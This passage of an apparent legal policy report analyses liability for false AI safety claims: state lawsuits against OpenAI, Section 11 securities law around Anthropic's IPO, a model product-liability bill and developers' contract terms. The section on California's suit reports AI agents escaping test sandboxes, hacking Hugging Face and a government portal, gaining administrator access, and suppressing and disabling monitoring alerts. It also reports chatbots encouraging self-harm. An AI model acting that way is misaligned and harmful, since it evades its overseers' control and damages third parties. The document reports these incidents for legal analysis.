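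State courts don't all apply the rule in the same way. In a 2003 case about homeopathic remedies, a California appeal court held that private claimants have to prove a claim false and cannot demand proof that it is true. But under a separate California statute, the attorney general can require an advertiser to produce the evidence behind its factual claims, and can seek a court order if the evidence is inadequate.

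### Two settled cases about accuracy

Workado, a small company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the tool worked properly only on academic writing, and that independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text, hardly better than chance. Workado paid no fine, but agreed to make no more accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence, and to keep that evidence.

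The Texas attorney general reached a similar settlement, also without a penalty, in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a rate of severe hallucinations (false statements generated by the AI) below one in 100,000. Supporting that figure would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, by the rule for clean test records explained earlier. The attorney general said the company's figures were likely inaccurate, which Pieces denied. Pieces agreed either to explain how it defined and calculated any such figure, or to have an independent auditor check its performance and keep its marketing in line with the findings.

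Both companies had published numbers, which are among the easiest safety or accuracy claims to check. But settlements like these do little to deter further false claims, because a company that only has to stop making a claim keeps whatever it has already earned from it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit of 16 November 2026 is much more ambitious. It is the first by a state specifically over cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, and it arose from the attack on Hugging Face in July. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. The introduction describes OpenAI's assurances in the state's own words and sets them against a series of alleged facts:

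| Assurance, as the state describes it | Facts alleged to contradict it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI tests models in secure sandboxes that they cannot break out of | Hundreds of agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Other agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems |
| OpenAI monitors its models robustly and oversees tests constantly | OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face |
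| OpenAI applies appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI deliberately omitted or removed protections during experiments and failed to follow its own internal policies |

The state's case looks strongest on monitoring. If OpenAI told the public that it was watching its tests constantly, it would have a hard time explaining why it learned of a days-long attack from the victim. A promise of "robust" monitoring would leave OpenAI more room to argue.

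The attack alone does not show that the sandbox was inadequate when OpenAI vouched for it. California could instead show that OpenAI lacked evidence for its assurance or repeated it after learning otherwise. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites an OpenAI agent's June intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal. That intrusion would help the state if OpenAI knew about it and kept making the same claims.

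The allegation about removed safeguards is less damaging than it may sound, because researchers have good reason to remove refusals during some tests. A developer cannot measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses every hacking request. Failing to disclose the removal becomes misleading if OpenAI gave the impression that the safeguards in its public products also applied in its research.

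Some of the state's evidence came later. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state cites this and a research report from the following month, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both are relevant mainly to anything OpenAI said afterwards. They would count against its earlier statements only if staff already knew about the problem or had failed to look for it.

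California cites 80 or more losses of control during testing that OpenAI itself reported. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

California makes two legal claims. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful", "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, so the attorney general can win without showing that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any customer lost money. The state can also challenge OpenAI's conduct as "unlawful" or "unfair", including allowing its agents to enter other people's systems. "Unlawful" practices can include breaches of other statutes, but the complaint's caption does not cite SB 53.

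The second claim, public nuisance, does not require a false statement. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatens many people and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. California could therefore lose on deception and still obtain an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models.

The state wants court orders, restitution, civil penalties, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from any misconduct. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring. He also said that discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public might never see that account if the case settles first.

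OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. His reply is a better defense against the nuisance claim than against the deception claim, because if every developer knew that agents can escape and misbehave, OpenAI had less excuse for telling the public that its sandboxes would contain them.

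The attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times, Myrow reports. On 16 September, OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents even when it was unsure of their significance, according to Mint. If the state is right that OpenAI is withholding the full list, that promise could become another disputed safety statement.

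### What counts as one violation

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 400 times that amount, but a deception suit can involve a very large number of violations.

In 2020 a San Diego judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, an implant that left some women with severe, lasting pain. The judge found 275,195 violations and set the penalty at $1,250 each, half the maximum. He counted individual communications, such as brochures and the instructions packed with the implants. He found 153,351 violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of its false advertising law, so a single brochure could count twice.

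An appeals court reduced the total to about $302 million in 2022. It removed roughly $42 million for conversations between sales staff and doctors, because the state had not proved what the sales staff said. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in 2023.

Written safety statements avoid that problem of proof, but the court still has to decide how many violations a false one counts as. If a false sentence on OpenAI's website were a single violation, the penalty would be at most $2,500 per defendant. In a 1979 case about newspaper advertising, a California appeals court allowed judges to count the people who read an advertisement or responded to it. If a million Californians read the sentence and the judge imposed the maximum for each, one defendant would owe $2.5 billion, the minimum needed to deter the $500 million lie in the easier of the earlier examples.

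A judge can impose far less than that. The law directs judges to consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted and how much the defendant can afford, and the Constitution forbids grossly excessive fines. Basing penalties on the number of readers also makes them far larger for a slogan inside a popular app than for a system card read by a few thousand specialists, even though investors, officials and other developers may rely heavily on the system card.

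### False assurances and dangerous products

The other state suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. They combine claims that OpenAI misled people with claims that its product is dangerous, and the two kinds of claim need different evidence. If OpenAI had said nothing about safety, the claims over false assurances would fail, but a negligence claim could still succeed.

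Florida sued first, on 1 June, with a ten-count suit, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Four counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices and one alleges fraudulent misrepresentation. The other five, for negligence, product liability and public nuisance, concern the product's dangers. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* accuses the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe" while ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That is four times California's figure.

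On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own courts. The states coordinated the filings and used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also object to descriptions of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

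Some of the alleged deception is indirect. The states argue that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit origins, the age ratings it claimed for its app, and a broken pledge to give safety research more computing power. An age rating is a fairly definite claim about who can safely use a product. The computing pledge is harder to use because breaking it does not prove that OpenAI was insincere when it made it, and parents choosing a chatbot may never have heard of it. The suits also allege dangerous conduct, such as giving bad medical advice and encouraging delusions, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

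Texas sued OpenAI in October under its consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Oregon followed on 17 November. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports two claims under the state's trade practices law, alongside claims of negligence, unjust enrichment and public nuisance. Oregon ties its claimed losses of at least $2.035 billion to the negligence and nuisance claims. For the trade practices claims, it seeks civil penalties for each wilful violation.

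Oregon does have one useful piece of test evidence. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, sent ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. A quarter of the time, the product offered no hotline, professional or other source of help. That result would plainly contradict a promise that the product always refers teenagers in crisis to help, but it would be weaker evidence against a statement that OpenAI had "built in protections", because the product offered help the rest of the time.

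Florida and Texas are also suing Sam Altman personally. Florida wants to hold him liable for what it calls reckless and wilful conduct. To hold an executive liable for a company's deception, a state generally has to show that he took part in it or had the power to control it, and public statements by Altman himself would make that easier to show. California and Oregon are suing only OpenAI entities.

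Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same California statute as the attorney general, but opens by arguing that the companies' warnings are true. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and says of such warnings that "Defendants are not wrong". The nonprofits argue that companies that admit such dangers and cannot reliably control their models must stop.

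Developers may conclude from this that a reassuring statement can get them sued for deception and that a frank one can be used as evidence of danger. But the nonprofits cannot win penalties and ask only for an injunction. They must also show that they lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can do this by diverting its own resources to counter a business practice.

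The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at a school. According to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, the province accuses the company of failing to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, so the case concerns OpenAI's conduct rather than its public statements.

By early December 2026, no court had publicly ruled on the merits of any of these government suits. Courts may rule on private cases first. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss suits by survivors and victims' families over a shooting at Florida State University. But those suits seek to hold OpenAI liable for its chatbot's role in the shooting, so a ruling may reveal little about how courts would treat deception claims.

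### The federal investigation

The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation, which Myrow notes could take years. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the investigation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency can issue civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas, so it could ask each developer for the evidence behind its safety statements and compare the answers. A developer that had done far less testing than its rivals before making the same claim would have trouble arguing that its evidence was reasonable.

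Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. This makes later suits more practical, because a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after such a demand.

### How the defences might fare

OpenAI could argue that a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" is puffery, and a court might well agree if the phrase stood alone. But fairly general assurances can imply specific precautions. The hotel group Wyndham told customers that it protected their personal data with standard industry practices, and hackers then broke into its systems three times. The FTC alleged that Wyndham lacked basic protections such as firewalls. In 2014 a federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the deception claim, and the company settled the following year. A promise to test agents in isolated environments is more specific than Wyndham's wording.

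Under the FTC's policy, phrasing a statement as an opinion gives a company only partial protection. If OpenAI wrote that it believed its sandboxes were secure, the important evidence would be what its engineers had told the people who approved the sentence. An unanswered warning that agents could reach the internet would badly weaken its defense.

The lack of customers who relied on a statement is a weak defence against an attorney general, but it suggests that materiality will be hard to prove. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care how OpenAI isolates unreleased models. Hugging Face cared a great deal, but as the victim of an attack, not as a misled customer. California's best answer is probably that OpenAI's control over its agents in testing matters to businesses deciding whether to give those agents access to their computers. To win restitution, California would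 also need evidence that OpenAI obtained money or property through the deception.

OpenAI could also point to the limitations it disclosed. The complaint itself says that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings make it harder to claim that OpenAI hid the general danger, but they show that it understood why secure testing mattered. A warning that AI agents can be dangerous does not correct a false claim that a particular environment will contain them, and the FTC does not let a company correct a prominent claim in small print elsewhere. OpenAI would have a much stronger defense if, before July, it had said next to the assurance that its sandboxes might fail and that it might not notice for days.

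## Joint liability of companies, directors and underwriters for false statements

The states are suing OpenAI and, in some cases, Sam Altman. When a company sells shares to the public in the United States, investors can sue many more people. If the document the company files for the sale contains a false statement, its directors, the banks underwriting the sale and sometimes its auditor may all owe investors money, even if none of them wrote the statement or knew it was false. That gives people outside the company's management a reason to check the statement before the company files it.

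### Who is liable under Section 11

Congress created this liability in Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, after the stock market crash of 1929. Before a company can sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the company to investors. Section 11 applies if the registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled. Investors can sue:

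- the company;
- everyone who signed the registration statement, including the chief executive and most of the board;
- every director, whether or not they signed;
- the underwriters, which are the banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them to investors;
- auditors and other experts, but only for the parts that name them, with their consent, as having prepared or certified them.

Section 15 extends liability to anyone who controls a liable company, unless they neither knew nor had reasonable grounds to know the relevant facts. At Anthropic, this could include founders who are not directors. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

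Investors do not have to prove that anyone lied or was careless, and those who buy within about a year of the offering do not have to show that they relied on the statement. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, unless the buyer already knew the truth. For a safety statement, this removes the need to prove the speaker's state of mind, which is one of the hardest things to prove.

Liability is joint and several, with some limits. An underwriter owes at most the total offering price of the shares it underwrote, unless it received special benefits from the company. Outside directors, who do not work for the company, owe only in proportion to their responsibility, unless they knew the statement was false. If a jury found an outside director 2% responsible for a $1 billion loss, the director would owe $20 million. This could rise to $30 million if other defendants could not pay, and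 higher if some victims were small investors who had lost a large part of their savings.

### The defence that makes others check

Everyone on the list except the company has a due diligence defence. They escape liability if they prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. If an expert certified part of the statement, the others do not have to investigate that part, as long as they had no reasonable grounds to think it false.

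A federal court in New York applied a demanding standard in *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a case about a bowling-alley builder that went bankrupt. The lead underwriter's lawyers had asked the managers sensible questions but had not checked the answers against the company's contracts and minutes. The judge held the lead underwriter liable, along with the other banks that had relied on its work. He also held liable a director who had joined the board only a few weeks before the offering.

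WorldCom, a telecoms company, hid billions of dollars of costs. In the litigation that followed, a judge ruled in 2004 that underwriters cannot rely on accounts, even audited ones, if there are warning signs. The banks that had sold WorldCom's bonds paid about $6 billion to settle.

Suppose a prospectus states that a filter checks every public request to a model for attempts to get help with biological weapons. The underwriters would need to see logs and incident reports, and probably talk to the engineers, rather than rely on a manager's assurance. They can insist on this access because they can refuse to sell the shares.

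A bank has much less to gain from a lie than the company does. If it earns $50 million for selling $5 billion of shares, a 5% chance of having to pay $1 billion cancels out its whole fee. The bank can protect itself by having the company correct a false statement, but it can also ask the company to delete the statement or replace it with something vague, and investors then learn less.

The rule on experts has rarely been used for safety, but it could be. If a developer included an outside evaluator's report in its prospectus, with the evaluator's consent, the evaluator could be liable for that part unless it had investigated reasonably. The evaluator would then risk money as well as its reputation. But a small nonprofit would probably refuse consent or be unable to pay damages, and the banks could cite its report as a reason not to investigate for themselves.

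### Statements outside the registration statement

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company "will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Section 11 does not cover that promise, because he made it outside the registration statement. Investors would have to sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on securities fraud.

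| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect | Any statement made in connection with buying or selling securities, including system cards, blog posts and interviews |
| Main defendants | Company, signatories, directors, underwriters and named experts | Whoever made the statement |
| Fault | None needed for the company; the others must prove that they took care | Claimants must prove intent or recklessness |
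| Cause of the loss | Defendants must prove that the falsehood did not cause it | Claimants must prove that it did |
| Investors protected | Those who can trace their shares to the offering | Anyone who bought or sold at a price the falsehood distorted |

Claimants under Rule 10b-5 must also show reliance, although courts usually presume it if the shares trade in an efficient market. Intent is harder to prove because, before claimants can demand any internal documents, they must allege facts that make intent or recklessness at least as plausible as an innocent explanation.

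Because Amodei's statement is a promise, investors would have to show that he did not mean it. In a review on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as treating a slowdown as a matter for the whole industry, not for Anthropic alone, and a claimant could point to that difference. But Anthropic halted general releases of its new advanced models eleven days later, which is good evidence that Amodei was sincere.

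### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the offering's 22 underwriters, any of which could lose money if the final registration statement contains a false safety statement.

Anthropic made relatively few factual statements about safety. It told investors that it has strict guardrails and trusted access programmes designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Records could show whether these exist. But the statement that a guardrail is "designed to" block misuse would still be true if the guardrail failed.

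Anthropic phrased other statements as beliefs. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company as writing, "We believe that frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment". This is an opinion about what companies should do, and gives no information about how much Anthropic invests.

Most of what the company wrote about safety discloses risk. It said of its efforts to reduce catastrophic risks that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the company used the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times, but also warned that it might not achieve it.

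Such warnings protect a company only if they are accurate. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over its warning that someone could misuse its users' data. The investors alleged that Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but then dismissed it without a ruling. Anthropic seems to have been careful about the accuracy of its warnings. Hindustan Times reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it warned investors that autonomous models can cause unintended harm.

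Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that the draft prospectus Reuters reviewed in September did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety research. The most checkable figure came from a separate statement, in which Anthropic had said that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Internal records could confirm or refute that figure, but investors could challenge it only under Rule 10b-5 unless the final prospectus repeated it.

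A company can also be liable under Section 11 for being more cautious than it led investors to expect. thezvi argues that Anthropic downplayed in the filing how much it would sacrifice for safety. If Anthropic had already decided to hold back its next models when the registration statement took effect, investors could claim that the statement omitted a material fact. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had made such a decision.

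### Fact, puffery and opinion in court

In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that, under Section 11, a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later sued it over payments from drug makers.

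The company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if the sentence contains a false fact, as "we believe our model is safe because outside biologists tested it" would if they had not. It can also be liable if leaving out facts about the basis for its opinion made the statement misleading. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer would be in a similar position if it said it believed its safeguards met its own standard but nobody had compared the two. It would not have to disclose every doubt, and leaving out one junior researcher's disagreement would probably not make the statement misleading.

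Companies often avoid liability for vague statements about compliance too. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with the law. Regulators then found widespread failures in its Medicare business and temporarily stopped it from enrolling new customers. A federal appeals court ruled for Cigna in 2019 because it considered the statements too generic for investors to rely on.

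An explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people in 2010. Massey had repeatedly told investors that safety came first, and had cited injury rates that compared well with the industry's. Investors sued, alleging that the rates were false. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and the company that had since bought Massey settled it for $265 million. A criminal jury later convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, but acquitted him of the charges over statements to investors.

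After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded that same year and killed 11 people, investors sued BP over its earlier descriptions of its safety systems. A judge in Texas dismissed claims based on several vague statements, but allowed a claim that BP had described a new safety management system without disclosing that it would not cover rigs owned by contractors, like the Deepwater Horizon. In 2015 an appeals court refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a class for their whole loss from the disaster, pointing out that some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. Anthropic's investors could face the same objection, since they bought shares in a company that had warned them about catastrophe.

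Boeing's false reassurance was easier to prove. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, the company said publicly that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already found a safety problem with the plane's flight control software, which Boeing was redesigning. A second 737 MAX crashed a few months later. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC used a provision that only required it to show negligence, but most courts do not let private investors sue under that provision.

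The Massey, BP and Boeing cases did not involve Section 11, but courts apply much the same tests for puffery and materiality under it. Anthropic's description of its guardrails is probably closer to Cigna's statement than to Massey's. The 6% figure is more like an injury rate, so if it were badly wrong, the company could not call it puffery, though investors would still have to show that it was material.

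### What a fall to $70 would cost

Anthropic sold its shares at $83. Section 11 damages are the price the investor paid, up to a maximum of the offering price, minus what the share was worth when the investor sued. An investor who had already sold uses the sale price instead. Suppose the final prospectus contained a material falsehood and the shares were worth $70 when investors sued:

| Investor | Actual loss per share | Damages per share under the formula |
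|---|---|---|
| Bought at $83 and still holds | $13 | $13 |
| Bought at $97.17, the first day's closing price, and still holds | $27.17 | $13 |
| Bought at $83 and sold at $75 before the suit | $8 | $8 |
| Bought at $111.50, the first day's opening price, and sold at $90 before the suit | $21.50 | $0 |

The damages would not rise if the price fell further during the lawsuit, but they would fall to $7 if the price recovered and an investor sold at $76.

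The offering was for 980 million shares, so damages of $13 a share would total at most $12.74 billion. The real total would be lower, because some investors would have sold earlier at a higher price and others could not trace their shares to the offering.

Defendants can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall in the share price. Suppose Anthropic's price falls to $78 in a slump in technology shares, then to $70 on news that a test described in the prospectus never took place. If the defendants prove that the slump caused the first $5 of the $13 loss, damages fall to $8 a share, or at most $7.84 billion. They bear the burden of proof, so they lose this argument if the evidence is unclear.

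These amounts are large but may not deter the company itself. Anthropic sold 956.35 million of the shares, and existing shareholders sold the other 23.65 million, according to Mint. If a lie raised the offering price by $5, Anthropic would gain about $4.8 billion. If the truth came out and the shares fell to $5 below the offering price, the damages would be about $4.9 billion. A company that lied and was always caught would therefore roughly break even, and one with any real chance of escaping would profit on average. In the earlier formula, the penalty L is about equal to the gain b, but deterrence requires L to exceed b/p.

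The share price could fall by more than the lie originally raised it, since investors who discover one lie may stop trusting the rest of the prospectus. But a successful first day gives the company some protection, because the shares would have to fall almost 15% from their first-day close of $97.17 before any investor had damages under Section 11. Directors and banks are a stronger check on the company partly because they gain much less from a higher share price.

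Investors must also sue within a year of when they discovered the falsehood, or should have, and within three years of the offering. If nobody discovers a falsehood about Anthropic's safeguards until 2030, it will be too late for a Section 11 claim.

### Tracing shares to the offering

Only investors who can trace their shares to the registration statement can sue under Section 11. Tracing is easy for a fund that bought from an underwriter at $83, but harder for somebody who bought on the Nasdaq, because brokers hold nearly all American shares in a common pool and cannot tell where a particular share came from.

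In most offerings, buyers can at first trace their shares to the registration statement, because insiders agree not to sell for several months and every share on the market comes from the offering. But in 2019 the software company Slack listed its shares without a traditional offering, and registered and unregistered shares traded together from the first day. The investor Fiyyaz Pirani sued over Slack's registration statement, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2023 that Section 11 covers only shares that a buyer can trace to that statement.

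Early insider sales at Anthropic could create a similar problem. Mint reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. Unless the offering's registration statement covered those shares, they would have mixed with the ones sold in the offering. The 23.65 million shares that existing shareholders sold in the offering don't add to this problem, because the registration statement covered them.

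Suppose employees sold 20 million unregistered shares on the first day. About 98% of the shares on the market would still have come from the offering, but investors' claims might fail anyway. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected claims by investors in a company called pcOrder even though more than 90% of its publicly traded shares came from the registered offering. The court held that this high probability did not prove that the claimants' own shares came from the offering.

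Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* reports that investors traded 857.3 million Anthropic shares on the first day, some of them more than once. Many people who had bought at $83 may have sold at a profit, which would leave them with nothing to claim. The people who bought from them may have losses but no way to trace their shares. These buyers could still sue under Rule 10b-5 if they could prove intent or recklessness.

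The prospectus also described a private sale of up to $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven industrial partners. Section 11 does not cover private sales, so those partners would have to rely on Rule 10b-5 or on warranties in their contracts.

### Who receives the money and who pays it

Section 11 compensates investors for a fall in the value of their shares, not the people an AI model harms. If a false safety statement led to a cyberattack that shut down a hospital, but Anthropic's shares stayed above $83, nobody could recover anything under Section 11.

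When the company pays, its current shareholders indirectly bear the cost, including claimants who still own shares. If the company is close to bankruptcy, paying investors may also leave less money for injured people. But investors have the money and lawyers to sue over a false statement, and the evidence they uncover could help others.

Anthropic could pay a large judgment. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. Investors would therefore have little need to collect from individual directors. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which reduces the directors' risk further by paying legal costs and settlements. These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, but only after a final court ruling, so a director who settles can stay covered.

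*Outside Director Liability* (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid from their own pockets. In the best known, WorldCom, twelve former directors paid about $25 million between them as part of the settlement. The investors' lead representative had insisted on personal payments.

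Companies also promise to indemnify their directors and underwriters, or cover what they owe. The SEC considers it against public policy to indemnify directors for liability under the Securities Act. In 1969 a federal appeals court refused to let an underwriter that knew of a falsehood recover its losses from the company. An underwriter that could always recover its losses this way would have little financial reason to check the company's claims. But most cases settle, so no court decides whether the indemnity was valid.

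Indemnities and insurance weaken the incentive that Section 11 creates, but do not remove it. A bank cannot count on a collapsed company to reimburse it, and executives may fear years of litigation even if an insurer pays for it.

### Joint liability along the AI supply chain

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures that would apply joint liability to companies that build, distribute and use AI models. The bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, concerns defective models, not false statements, and has no legal force until a state adopts it.

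Under the bill, a frontier model would count as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. If a defective model caused harm, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a sufficiently direct ("proximate") cause would be jointly and severally liable. The court would then divide the cost among them, taking into account how much each contributed to the harm and the defect, and what access each had to information about the model's risks.

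Suppose a cloud company resells a developer's model to a hospital, and a defect injures a patient. The damages are $10 million, and the court assigns 70% to the developer, 20% to the cloud company and 10% to the hospital. The patient could collect the full $10 million from any of the three. If the hospital paid, it could seek $7 million from the developer and $2 million from the cloud company. If the developer were bankrupt, the patient would still get the full amount, and the hospital and the cloud company would bear the developer's $7 million.

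Joint liability can therefore help with the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $5 billion cannot pay for a $200 billion catastrophe, but its distributors might be able to pay for much more of it. Big technology companies that resold Anthropic's models accounted for 47% of its revenue in 2025, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*, which relied on the September draft of the prospectus.

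The bill's weakness is that many deployers can do little to prevent the harm. The institute itself writes that they have limited ability to test models or make them safe. Section 11 lets a bank escape liability by investigating carefully, but the bill offers deployers no such defence. A hospital that lacked information would bear a smaller final share of the cost, but the patient could still collect the full amount from it first. Small companies might avoid advanced models or be unable to afford insurance. Since the 1980s, many American states have restricted joint and several liability because of similar concerns about defendants who were only slightly at fault.

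The Future of Life Institute's promotional summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), misleadingly states that liability falls only on frontier developers, not on startups or ordinary software developers. It also states that distributors and deployers can be jointly liable. The bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses a frontier model, even for their own purposes, so a startup that built a product on Claude would qualify as one.

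The bill would also cancel contracts that require distributors or deployers to cover a frontier developer's liability. This would stop powerful developers from shifting the cost to customers who cannot inspect their models, but it would also prevent some reasonable bargains, such as a lower price for a customer that agrees to bear the risk of an unusual use. The developer could still promise to cover its customers' losses.

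Another objection is that developers might stop publishing model weights, which independent researchers need for much of their work. A developer would remain the manufacturer if somebody later modified its model in a way the developer should have foreseen, and people often remove safety training from models with published weights. Supporters could reply that developers should consider foreseeable misuse before they publish weights, especially since they cannot withdraw them afterwards.

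The bill would require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and a court could draw an unfavourable inference if any were missing. Those records could also show whether a developer's published safety statements were true. But a developer that lied about its tests would owe nothing under the bill unless its model was defective and caused harm.

A law closer to Section 11 would make large distributors liable for false safety statements that they repeat to customers, unless they had reasonably investigated the statements. A cloud company can demand a developer's test records in a way that a hospital cannot. But it might be less independent than an underwriter. Google and Amazon both resell Anthropic's models and own shares in the company, so they could gain far more from a reassuring statement than a bank earns in underwriting fees.

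## Warranties, indemnities and escrow in contracts

A hospital that cannot demand a developer's test records could still ask the developer to write a safety statement into their contract. If the statement proved false, the hospital could sue for breach of warranty. Developers' standard terms give customers very little warranty protection of this sort, although OpenAI's leave limited room for it.

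### What developers promise customers now

In 2023, AI developers' contract terms heavily favoured the developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), all five developers it examined sold their services "as is" and disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy. Anthropic also required business customers to indemnify it against almost any claim connected with their access to its models, even if they had followed its rules.

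Developers have since become more generous, but mainly about copyright. Their standard business terms now compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main warranty | The service will match its documentation | Anthropic has authority to sign, and the deal breaks none of its corporate rules | Google has authority to sign and will obey the laws that apply to its service |
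| Usual limit on liability | The customer's payments over 12 months | The customer's fees over 12 months | The customer's fees over 12 months |
| Indemnity for customers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Statements made outside the contract | The contract replaces them | The contract replaces them | The customer agrees that it did not rely on them |

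The OpenAI column follows the Services Agreement that took effect on 31 May 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, records a newer version, in force since 1 January 2026, with the same limit on liability. OpenAI's terms for US government agencies, which a reseller was distributing in May 2026, include the same documentation warranty.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's liability to a third party. Google Cloud will cover a customer if a copyright owner sues over the data Google trained its models on or the output they generate. This indemnity would therefore cover a hospital that used the models if a publisher sued it over copyright, but not if a patient sued because a safeguard the developer had advertised did not exist.

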